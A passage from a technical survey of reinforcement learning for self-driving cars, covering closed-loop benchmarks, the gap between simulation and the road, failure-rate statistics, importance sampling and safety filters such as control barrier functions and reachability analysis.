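| LTFv6, as released | 4.34 | 26.5 | 0.23 |
| LTFv6, more imitation | 0.60 | 12.8 | 0.24 |
| LTFv6, OPTED | 1.67 | 41.8 | 0.43 |
| VaVAM, as released | 6.78 | 3.9 | 0.08 |
| VaVAM, more imitation | 4.43 | 25.2 | 0.18 |
| VaVAM, OPTED | 6.20 | 37.1 | 0.25 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.57 | 55.2 | 0.92 |

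More imitation training cut LTFv6's open-loop error to a seventh but halved its closed-loop score. An engineer who judged by open-loop error alone would pick the worst of the three versions. Open-loop error is still informative, since Alpamayo 1.5, a much larger NVIDIA model, had both the smallest error and the highest closed-loop score. But Alpamayo took 940 milliseconds to produce each plan, which Da Col and colleagues consider too slow for a moving car.

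Despite OPTED's gains, LTFv6 caused a collision in 23.4 per cent of scenes after the training, up from 10.2 per cent. Da Col and colleagues attribute this increase to the car driving further before anything goes wrong, and report that the distance between collisions is about the same as before. On a private set of scenes used for a public competition, LTFv6's score rose only from 25.1 to 32.2. Even the better student had an infraction every 430 metres, in traffic that never reacted to it.

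The study also compares the two kinds of output. The teacher covered 1.75 km per infraction when its own acceleration and steering commands drove the car, but only 0.78 km when the software converted its driving into planned paths for AlpaSim's controller to follow. The policy was the same in both cases, so the loss came from the conversion and the controller. However, the comparison favours direct commands because the teacher had learned with them.

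### Traffic made of copies

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) made traffic reactive by having the policy drive every vehicle in the scene. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws road users as plain boxes and lane markings as strips. The images are crude, but one graphics processor can simulate 50,000 driving steps a second.

A small teacher model first learned from exact positions over 25 billion steps of reinforcement learning. A student model that took in Gigapixel's simple images then learned to match the teacher's paths over 150 million steps. Finally, the team adapted the student's image-processing layers to real camera images and left its planning layers unchanged. No stage used human driving as a training target.

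On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark built from reconstructed real scenes, a student network that outputs one path scored 33.2 out of 100, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. A student network that proposes 64 paths and picks one scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for its imitation-trained counterpart.

Most of the benefit came from practising in closed loop rather than from reactive traffic. When the single-path student learned in Gigapixel without driving, it scored 18.6. Letting it drive one car in each scene raised the score to 30.1, and letting it drive all the cars raised it to 33.2. Part of that last gain may come from extra data, because every car then supplies training examples.

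Copies of a policy may also learn conventions that human drivers don't follow, such as always giving way at a certain distance. Rowe and colleagues reduce this risk by randomly varying the weights in each car's reward, so that some cars drive cautiously and others aggressively. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow recorded paths.

On HUGSIM's hardest level, where other cars try to cause collisions, the 64-path self-play student scored 21.6 and its imitation-trained counterpart 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found in individual runs that the imitation-trained car tended to drive fast and escape its attackers, while the self-play car gave way and often got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the imitation-trained car collided at an average of 5.27 m/s and the self-play car at 1.95 m/s. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so this difference implies about seven times as much energy in the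 imitation-trained car's collisions. The car that scored higher on the hardest level is therefore likely to cause more severe injuries when it collides.

### Where the simulator and the road differ

The simulation gap is the difference between the simulator's behaviour and that of the real vehicle and road. Early researchers paid little attention to differences between the simulated and real vehicle. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) observed that learned lane-keeping policies "hardly consider vehicle dynamics".

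Tyre grip is the most dangerous thing to get wrong. The shortest distance in which a car can stop from speed $v$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the grip of the tyres on the road and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². From 20 m/s, a car needs 23 metres on dry tarmac with $\mu = 0.9$ and 41 metres on a wet road with $\mu = 0.5$. A policy that has learned to brake 25 metres from a queue would stop in time on the dry road. On the wet one it would hit the queue at about 12 m/s.

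Braking and turning also share the same grip. The forward acceleration $a_x$ and the sideways acceleration $a_y$ have to stay within what engineers call the friction circle:

$$a_x^2 + a_y^2 \le (\mu g)^2.$$

The OPTED experiments show that test results for a policy that plans paths also depend on the controller that follows them. VaVAM does not observe its own speed and learned mostly from slow driving, so on motorways it planned paths that were far too slow. AlpaSim's standard controller limited braking but not sideways acceleration, and it turned a plan the car could not follow into a swerve. Da Col and colleagues added the friction circle to the controller, which limits combined braking and sideways acceleration to what the tyres can grip. The closed-loop score of the OPTED version rose from 37.1 to 50.6 without any change to the network.

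Load and slope matter more to a policy that commands the pedals directly than to one that works through a tracking controller. A brake force that slows a 1,500-kilogram car at 4 m/s² slows it at only 3.2 m/s² with 400 kilograms of passengers and luggage, and stopping from 20 m/s then takes 63 metres instead of 50. A 6 per cent downhill slope adds about 0.6 m/s² of unwanted acceleration. A tracking controller that measures and corrects speed can compensate for both, but only within the limits of tyre grip. Delays in the steering and brakes widen the gap between simulation and the road for both kinds of policy.

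In *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022), researchers drove a real car on a closed track among simulated vehicles and traffic lights. Road slope and weather changed the car's fuel economy by 2 to 3 per cent depending on the direction of travel, so they ran every experiment in both directions and averaged the results.

Camera input adds another gap between simulation and real driving. Gigapixel draws scenes with boxes and strips, which cannot represent debris, rain or low sun. Rowe and colleagues trained the image layers to give similar internal signals for a real photograph and Gigapixel's drawing of the same scene. Without that step, the single-path student scored 18.5 instead of 33.2.

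### Randomising the simulator

Developers can measure some of these properties and correct the simulator. For the rest, they often use domain randomisation, which gives each training run a different set of properties $\xi$, such as grip, mass, slope, delay and camera noise. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi_\theta, \xi)\big].$$

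A policy that has driven with many combinations is less likely to depend on one exact value. If it cannot detect grip, however, it has to choose one braking point for every road. To stop safely from 20 m/s at $\mu = 0.4$, it must start braking 51 metres ahead, more than twice the distance a dry road requires. If its inputs include the last few seconds, it may detect that gentle braking slowed the car less than usual and start braking earlier.

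The developer also has to choose the range of conditions to randomise. A narrow range may leave out conditions on the real road, and a wide one can produce a car that drives too cautiously. Because training maximises average performance, a policy can score well and still drive badly on ice if ice is rare, as in the earlier fog example. Developers can't randomise a fault they haven't thought of, such as the reflections that made Ivanov and colleagues' racing car crash. Someone who tampers with the simulator can exploit the policy's dependence on it.

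### Learning in a real car

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) avoided the gap between simulation and real driving by training the policy in the car itself. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, they used a simulator with randomly generated roads, textures and weather to choose the training settings. They then trained the policy from random weights in a modified Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, on 250 metres of private road.

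DDPG trained the policy on images from one forward camera, the car's speed and its steering angle. The policy commanded the steering angle directly but set only a target speed, and a conventional controller operated the throttle. The reward was forward speed until the run ended, so the policy learned to travel as far as possible before the safety driver took over.

The driver could take over with the steering wheel, brake, throttle or emergency stop. A run also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. At that speed, half a degree of steering error moves the car in the earlier bicycle example about one centimetre sideways in a second, so the driver had plenty of time to react. The exploration noise changed gradually, and the team found that the driver could anticipate it more easily when it was weaker and returned quickly to zero.

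| Policy | Training runs | Training time (min) | Metres per takeover | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 37 | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 15 | no takeover | 0 |

Compressing the images made little difference in the simulator but cut the number of training runs in the car by two thirds. If the team had tested only in simulation, it could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method worked better.

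The experiment showed that a car can learn to follow a lane in minutes, but it gives very little evidence about safety. The table shows each method's best result, on the same road where the policy trained. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could end the run and exclude it from training, so the policy did not learn to deal with traffic. Kendall and colleagues also note that the reward becomes less informative as the driving improves, because takeovers become rare.

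### A hundred cars on a motorway

The CIRCLES project tested learned cruise controllers in ordinary motorway traffic, using about 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The test aimed to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes how the team built the controllers.

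The automation controlled only speed and left steering to the driver. The team trained two policies with PPO. One commanded acceleration directly, and the other changed the speed and gap settings of the car's adaptive cruise control, which then controlled acceleration and braking. The team deployed the second, partly because it had gained access to cars that supported control through these settings. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) explains that some carmakers' vehicles accept torque or acceleration requests, while others accept only cruise-control settings.

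The policy that drove on the motorway therefore left low-level control, including braking, to the cruise control. Jang and colleagues write that the cars had many other failsafes. The undeployed policy had its own rule, which forced the car to brake at 3 m/s² when an adjusted time to collision fell below six seconds. Its simulator assumed that the car reached each commanded acceleration instantly.

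The training simulator had a single lane. The first car replayed a speed recording from the same motorway, and the others followed a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance, with settings that made traffic waves grow. A replayed car can't react to the others, but this matters less here than in most driving tests because drivers rarely respond to the car behind. The team added a lane-change model to check how the policies handled cars cutting in. A central server supplied a target speed based on traffic data about three minutes old.

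The reward penalised fuel use by the controlled car and the cars following it, strong acceleration, departures from the target speed, and gaps that were too small or too large. Some limit on the gap was essential because the controlled car could otherwise have saved the most fuel by stopping.

In simulation, with the deployed controller running on 4 per cent of cars, fuel use per mile fell by 17 to 23 per cent in a stop-and-go wave, depending on the version of the speed planner. It fell by about 3 per cent in a bottleneck and not at all in free-flowing traffic. The controller used one policy at low speeds and another at high speeds. The low-speed policy alone would have saved 25 to 29 per cent in free-flowing traffic, but by driving 28 to 34 per cent slower.

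*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (brainai-pro, 2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, reports that energy use around the controlled cars fell by 15 to 20 per cent in the road test. This figure is less certain than the simulated ones, because nobody can rerun the same morning's traffic without the controlled cars. It also doesn't measure risk. The test showed that a learned speed policy can work in real traffic with far more than a handful of cars, when a driver steers and a conventional controller works the brakes.

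### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

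Kendall and colleagues' best policy drove 250 metres without a takeover, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its takeover rate is 12 per kilometre, or one every 83 metres. If each of 100 cars drove 500 miles without a crash, the bound on the crash rate would be about one per 17,000 miles. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below one event per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles with no events, or about 474 million with one.

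In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which they put at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites their work for the conclusion that road testing alone would take billions of kilometres.

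Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. The rate is not constant if the car drives well on dry roads and badly on ice, so 300 million sunny miles are little evidence of safety in winter. Miles are not independent when every car runs the same software. Engadget reports that a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis on the road in Wuhan.

Less serious events take fewer miles to measure. Three million miles without an event are enough to bound its rate at one per million miles. But a developer who uses minor crashes as evidence about deaths has to assume that the rates of both fall together, and that assumption could fail for a policy that brakes late but never scrapes a kerb.

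### After a model update

The calculation applies to one unchanged system. A fleet that covers five million miles a week would need 60 weeks to reach 300 million. Its developer will probably update the software before then, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count.

That is too harsh for a small correction to conventional code, because an engineer may be able to show which situations it affects. Retraining can change a policy's output in almost every situation, as it did in Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control experiment. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, an engineer can count the decisions that changed. A retrained steering policy will give slightly different angles almost everywhere, and in closed loop these differences can add up to a different path.

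A developer could give the old miles partial credit, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda \lesssim \frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + w\, n_{\text{old}}}.$$

With 200 million miles on the old version and 20 million on the new one, all free of events, the bound is 15 per 100 million miles if the weight $w$ on the old miles is 0, 2.5 if it is 0.5, and 1.4 if it is 1. Here the choice of weight affects the bound more than the new miles do. Running both versions through the same simulated scenes can help justify a weight, but only for differences that the simulator can reproduce.

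### Making rare events frequent

Most miles contain no danger and so provide almost no information about crashes. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, then

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

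where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not.

Suppose one overtaking driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously. The tester makes this happen in half of 1,000 simulated overtakes, and the car crashes after five of the cut-ins. Each crash counts for $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ instead of 1. The estimate is $5 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or one crash per million overtakes. Without making cut-ins more frequent, the tester would have needed about five million overtakes to see five crashes.

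This is harder in real traffic, where several drivers make hundreds of small decisions in one minute. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If the tester alters every decision, the weights vary so much that the average becomes useless.

Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the cars around the vehicle being tested (*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). These cars learn from data on ordinary driving when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, because crashes were otherwise too rare for the algorithm to learn from.

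Researchers drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks while software inserted simulated traffic around it. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. At the top of that range, 3,000 test miles could provide about as much information as 300 million ordinary ones.

The estimate's accuracy depends on $p(x)$. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common as the traffic data suggest, the true crash rate from them is five times the estimate. The search can also find only crashes that arise from conditions it can vary. Training surrounding cars to cut in will not reveal steering errors caused by a dirty camera lens, and crashes the search never tries add nothing to the estimate.

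Newer tests often make traffic hostile without adjusting the results for how often such traffic occurs on real roads. The attackers on HUGSIM's hardest level expose real weaknesses, but the benchmark's average depends on how many hostile scenes its designers included. A developer therefore can't use the self-play student's low score on that level to estimate how often it would get stuck on a real road. Waymo uses an automated "Critic" to flag poor driving both on the road and in simulation. This helps engineers find difficult cases and fix faults, but they can't calculate a crash rate from a list of failures unless they also know how likely each situation is.

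### Fleet safety records

Robotaxis have now driven enough miles for a direct comparison of their crash rates with those of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars were in about 65 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget. Waymo itself reports a 94 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries. Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, Texas.

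The Waymo results are strong evidence about frequent events and weaker evidence about the rarest. Even if 200 million miles had passed without a particular kind of event, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, and those miles cover many versions of the software. A good average can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. For example, Waymo recalled its software after several taxis drove into flooded streets, and Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that failed to identify smoke.

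Fleet safety records measure whole systems, including the sensors, the maps, the runtime checks and the company's choice of where to drive, so they can't show how safe the learned controller is on its own. Suppose one company's policy proposes a fatal path once every 1,000 miles, and a checking layer misses one such path in 100,000. Another company's policy proposes a fatal path once every 100 million miles and has no checking layer. Both fleets would follow a fatal path about once every 100 million miles, so their records would look the same.

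## Checking and correcting actions while the car drives

A safety filter checks each action or planned path that a policy proposes, and corrects or replaces unsafe ones before the car carries them out. This avoids part of the difficulty of proving a policy safe in advance. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) explains that an offline proof has to cover every traffic situation the car might meet, and that engineers have to repeat it whenever the policy changes. A filter only has to find safe actions for the current situation, and it can stay the same when the policy changes. It also handles dangerous actions in the same way whether they come from a flawed reward or from tampering.

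### Finding the safe range

A filter can test every manoeuvre on a short list, but for a continuous range of accelerations it has to compute the limits of the safe values. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes safe actions from the smaller set that a filter can verify as safe. A sound filter sometimes rejects a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one, provided its model covers everything the car and the traffic might do.

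Suppose the filter calculates a safe acceleration limit of 1 m/s², and the policy proposes 2 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues describe three ways to keep the action safe. Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal, such as firm braking from a backup controller. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, which here is 1 m/s². Action masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses.

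For a list of manoeuvres, masking sets the probability of each unsafe entry to zero and scales up the rest. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the policy's whole range into the safe one:

$$\tilde a = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}} + s_{\min},$$

where $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the limits of the full range and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ those of the safe one. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the full range is −6 to 6 m/s² and the safe values run from −6 to 1, the largest range with the same centre is −1 to 1, which excludes hard braking. When only braking is safe, no such range exists.

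In tests on a simulated drone with five learning algorithms, all three methods kept the drone within its limits, while the unfiltered policies still broke them after training had settled. Replacing unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones earned the highest average reward and required the least intervention. Projection may have the disadvantage of leaving the vehicle at the edge of the safe range, where a small modelling error can make the action unsafe.

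The safe range can also have a gap in the middle. In the earlier example of a box in the lane, steering left or right is safe, but the values in between are not. Many projection methods assume a single unbroken range, so an engineer has to choose a side before the filter can correct the steering.

### A safe distance for one car following another

Many driving filters start from a safe following distance. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. One rule requires a car to leave enough room to stop if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

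Suppose the following car travels at speed $v$, accelerates at $a$ during a reaction delay $\rho$, and then brakes at $b$. The car ahead travels at $v_l$ and brakes at $b_l$ from the start. The following car then needs a gap of

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}.$$

Suppose two cars are 15 metres apart, both travelling at 25 m/s and able to brake at 6 m/s², and the following car takes 0.5 seconds to react when the leading car brakes. If the following car holds its speed during the delay, both cars have the same braking distance, so it needs a gap of only the 12.5 metres it travels before braking. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, it travels 12.75 metres during the delay and reaches 26 m/s, which adds 4.25 metres to its braking distance. It then needs a gap of 17 metres, 2 metres more than it has. The largest acceleration that is safe with a 15-metre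 gap is about 1.1 m/s², so a projection filter reduces the policy's 2 m/s² to that value.

If the following car has worn brakes and can slow at only 5 m/s², it needs a gap of about 23 metres even when coasting. The filter should have made it brake at 3.1 m/s² or more but approved a mild acceleration, so its guarantee was false. If the car ahead brakes fully, the following car will hit it after about 3.6 seconds at a closing speed of 6 m/s, even if the following car was only coasting.

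An error in the assumed braking does less harm if it affects both cars equally. If a wet road limits both to 5 m/s², the required gap is still the 12.5 metres that the following car coasts before it brakes. The danger comes from a difference between the two cars' brakes, and the following car cannot measure the brakes of the car ahead. An engineer could assume that the following car brakes at 5 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², but the required gap then grows to 36 metres, and other drivers will keep moving into it.

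Filters of this kind are meant to ensure what the Munich researchers call legal safety, which means that the car causes no collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. A driver who cuts in illegally can still cause a collision, even if the filter's braking limits are correct.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, $h(x)$, measures how much safety margin the car has in state $x$. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. Let the car's motion follow $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$, where $u$ is the command. The filter takes the policy's proposal, $u_{\mathrm{RL}}$, and solves

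$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\lVert u - u_{\mathrm{RL}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\gamma\,h(x).$$

The left side of the constraint is the rate at which the margin changes. The constraint allows a large margin to shrink quickly but does not allow a margin of zero to shrink at all, so a car that starts inside the safe set stays there. The constraint is linear in $u$, so a computer can solve the problem quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives the same kind of filter, notes that discrete-time versions suit reinforcement learning especially well because the policy acts at intervals.

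Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, applied this to motorway driving. The policy commanded acceleration and turning rate directly, with no planned path in between. For the distance to the car ahead, the barrier function is the gap minus the difference between the two cars' braking distances. If the car ahead might brake at its limit, the constraint allows an acceleration of at most

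$$u_{\max} = b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

In the car-following example, $h$ is 15. With $\gamma = 3$, Wang's usual setting, the car may accelerate at up to 4.8 m/s². With $\gamma = 1$, it has to brake at 2.4 m/s² or more. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter intervene earlier, but also makes it more likely that no command satisfies all the constraints.

The result of 4.8 m/s² is much more permissive than the earlier 1.1 m/s² because Wang's formula assumes that there is no reaction delay and that both cars brake equally hard. At equal speeds, the required gap is therefore zero. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but the worn brakes in the example would violate them.

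Steering needs an extra step because a turn changes the car's heading before its position. Wang's filter therefore limits the car's sideways speed to $\gamma$ times its distance from the edge of the lane. With $\gamma = 3$, the car may move sideways at up to 2.7 m/s when it is 0.9 metres from the edge, and at up to 0.9 m/s when it is 0.3 metres away.

Wang tested the filter on 40-second scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, with the policy replacing one recorded car. A policy trained and tested without the filter collided in 3.07 per cent of test scenes. A policy trained and tested with it never collided, and reached its goal more often. In a simulator where other cars reacted, however, the filtered policy reached its goal in 68.78 per cent of runs. The unfiltered policy reached its goal in 88.01 per cent and collided in 0.89 per cent.

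### Barrier functions compared with online reachability

Instead of limiting the next command, a filter can compute where every road user might be over the next few seconds. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, used this method for a policy that outputs two seconds of control inputs at once, which amounts to a planned trajectory. The filter repeats the following steps every 0.4 seconds:

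1. It computes all the positions that other road users could reach without breaking the traffic rules.
2. It computes all the positions the car itself could reach and removes those that overlap with the others.
3. It finds the trajectory closest to the policy's proposal that stays in the remaining area and ends in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

Wang and Althoff compared the two filters by feeding random actions through both and varying the planning horizon from 0.04 to 4 seconds. As the horizon lengthened, the car caused a collision or left the road in a growing share of scenes with the barrier-function filter, but in none with the reachability filter. The barrier-function filter allowed for cars ahead braking hard in their own lanes, but not for cars changing lanes. In one scene, both filters' predictions were safe over 0.4 seconds, but over a full second only the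 reachability prediction included a neighbouring car's actual lane change.

The comparison favours reachability because Wang designed the barrier filter for a single step of 0.04 seconds. A barrier function may be good enough for a policy that sends new pedal and steering commands many times a second, but a policy that plans two seconds ahead needs a prediction that holds for that long.

Reachability analysis takes more computing. In a test with random actions at the two-second horizon, each check took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans. Wang and Althoff expect faster code to reduce this time, but a real car also needs a limit on how long any single check can take.

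In the same test, the filter found no safe speed plan from the starting position in 16.48 per cent of 2,816 scenes. In a further 11.51 per cent, another vehicle caused a collision. Wang and Althoff removed the scenes without a safe speed plan before training a policy. That policy caused no collisions and never left the road during training, and it learned much faster than an unfiltered one.

### Fixed braking rules

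A filter can be much simpler. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, used two rules that set a minimum braking force, from 0 for none to 1 for full. One depends on the headway $T$, the gap divided by the car's own speed:

$$b_T = \begin{cases} 0 & T > 1.6\ \text{s} \\ 1 - 0.5\,T & 1.0 < T \le 1.6 \\ 1.5 - T & 0.5 < T \le 1.0 \\ 1 & T \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

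The other rule works the same way but uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It starts braking at 2.5 seconds and brakes fully at one second. The car applies the largest of the braking forces set by the policy and the two rules. The headway rule is needed because the time to collision is undefined when two cars travel at the same speed, even if they are so close that they will crash if the leader brakes.

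In the car-following example, the headway is 0.6 seconds, so this filter brakes at 90 per cent of full force, whereas the safe-distance rule allowed mild acceleration.

| Filter | Response at 25 m/s with a 15 m gap |
|---|---|
| Safe distance, both cars brake at 6 m/s² | Accelerate at no more than 1.1 m/s² |
| Safe distance, following car brakes at 5 m/s² | Brake at 3.1 m/s² or more |
| Barrier function, $\gamma = 3$, no delay | Accelerate at no more than 4.8 m/s² |
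| Barrier function, $\gamma = 1$, no delay | Brake at 2.4 m/s² or more |
| Kuutti and colleagues' rules | Brake at 90 per cent of full force |

Engineers can verify any of these calculations by hand. The hard part is deciding which assumptions fit the car and the road.

Kuutti and colleagues trained a policy with DDPG to control the throttle and brake on a simulated single-lane motorway. The car collided 30 times during training without the safety rules and had no collisions when they were used.

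### Policies that depend on their filter

A policy trained with a filter never encounters the crashes the filter prevents, so it may not learn to avoid them. Wang tested this by switching the filter off after training.

| Training | Filter in test | Collisions (%) | Off road (%) | Reached goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | Off | 3.07 | 0.70 | 83.36 |
| With filter | On | 0 | 0 | 93.22 |
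| With filter | Off | 29.27 | 18.85 | 47.74 |
| With filter and penalty | On | 0 | 0 | 88.11 |
| With filter and penalty | Off | 4.33 | 0.34 | 89.95 |

After the filter that corrected its actions was removed, the policy trained with it collided almost ten times as often as the policy trained without a filter. Wang largely fixed this by reducing the reward during training in proportion to the size of each correction.

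Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain the cause, which they call action aliasing. If the filter caps acceleration at 1.1 m/s², proposals of 2 and 5 both become 1.1 and earn the same reward. The critic's estimate is then flat above the cap, so training has no reason to bring the proposals down. A penalty such as

$$w\,\lVert u_{\mathrm{RL}} - u^*\rVert^2$$

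restores the slope, because a proposal of 5 now costs more than a proposal of 2. The weight $w$ needs care. In one of their tasks, balancing a pendulum, large weights made performance much worse.

Developers can also build the filter into the policy and train through it. Markgraf and colleagues found that the training signal vanishes completely in the direction the filter corrects, and some training runs never converged. Extra penalties fixed this and sometimes produced better policies than treating the filter as part of the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. None of their four tasks involved driving.

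Kuutti and colleagues tested their policies for ten simulated hours with the braking rules off. The policy trained with the rules kept a minimum headway of 1.69 seconds, against 1.53 for the policy trained without them. A deliberately undersized network collided in all 120 tests when it had trained without the rules, and in none when it had trained with them. The policies trained with the rules lost points whenever they triggered one, and their reward already favoured a two-second headway, so the rules and the reward taught the same behaviour.

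A policy's performance without the filter matters even though the filter is meant to stay on when the car drives. The filter covers only the hazards its designers included, and a policy that constantly relies on it keeps the car at the edge of what the filter allows, where a small error in the filter's model is enough to cause a collision.

### Errors in what the filter observes

A filter can calculate correctly but allow too much acceleration because its measurements are wrong. In the car-following example, if the filter measures a gap of 15 metres but the true gap is 13, it sets the acceleration limit at 1.1 m/s² when it should be 0.2. If the car ahead is travelling at 24 m/s instead of the measured 25, coasting needs a gap of 16.6 metres instead of 12.5, so an error of 1 m/s in speed matters as much as an error of about four metres in distance.

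Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 metres in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. Wider margins would allow for less accurate sensors but make the car keep larger gaps. No margin helps if the cameras miss a vehicle entirely, because the filter then has no gap to check. Detecting an obstacle that isn't there is also dangerous, because it can make the filter brake hard in moving traffic.

### Steering and braking share the same grip

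Suppose the tyres can supply 9 m/s² in total. A bend that takes 6 m/s² sideways leaves about 6.7 m/s² for braking, so stopping from 25 m/s takes 47 metres instead of the 35 metres needed on a straight road. One filter might approve a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² and another braking at 8 m/s². Each is within the limit, but together they need 10 m/s², so the car slides.

Wang's filter avoids this by limiting steering and braking together, with 16 straight lines that approximate the friction circle from the inside. Wang and Althoff simplify the calculation by planning the speed first and limiting steering to the remaining grip, but this can miss solutions. In 1.13 per cent of their scenes, their filter found a safe speed plan at the start but no matching steering plan. They note that a different speed plan might have worked.

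The experiments also assume that the car can brake at up to 11.5 m/s², which is more than tyres can usually supply on a dry road. Engineers would have to lower that limit before fitting the filter to a real car, and lower it further for rain.

### When no action is safe

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and another car cuts in eight metres ahead at 20 m/s. If the other car then braked at 6 m/s², the first car would need a gap of almost 19 metres to avoid hitting it, even with immediate full braking, so no action passes the filter's test. But a crash isn't certain, because if the other car keeps its speed, a gap of about two metres is enough with full braking. The filter therefore has to choose the least dangerous action, and its guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

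In this situation, Wang's filter first drops the requirement to keep the full safe distance from the car behind and requires only that the two cars don't collide. If that isn't enough, it allows the car more time to return to the safe set, but keeps that time as short as possible.

Wang and Althoff's filter approves only trajectories that end in a safe state, so if the next check fails, the car can follow the rest of the last approved trajectory. This works as long as other drivers obey the rules assumed in the prediction. If that trajectory runs out, a simple emergency controller takes over. It brakes fully when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead, and otherwise accelerates fully to get away from the one behind.

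Other fallback controllers stop the car in its lane or at the roadside. Stopping may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, so the right fallback depends on the operational design domain. A filter that is too strict also interferes with ordinary driving. Krasowski warns that if the safety requirement is too crude, the only action a filter can verify as safe at a junction may be standing still.

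### Switching back and forth

A filter that repeatedly turns on and off can also make the car jerk. Kuutti and colleagues' headway rule jumps from no braking to 20 per cent braking at 1.6 seconds, which is a gap of 40 metres at 25 m/s. If a policy tends to follow at 39 metres, it closes the gap, the rule brakes, the gap opens, and the policy accelerates again. Their own policy had less incentive to follow that closely because its reward was highest at a two-second headway.

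One remedy is to keep braking until the gap is comfortably larger than the one that triggered the rule. Another is to let the correction grow gradually from zero, as a barrier function does.

Steering is harder to smooth because there can be safe angles on both sides of an obstacle. If the filter always picks the safe angle nearest the policy's output, a tiny change in that output can flip the command from left to right. The filter has to keep steering to the same side until the car is past the obstacle, even if the policy's output switches to the other side.

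### An independent layer or a single network

Waymo's onboard validation layer blocks any proposed trajectory that breaks a physical limit or a traffic law, or that risks a collision. The company objects to networks whose decisions are hard to explain, so the layer serves as a backstop. Waymo calls it "non-negotiable" for expanding a driverless service safely.

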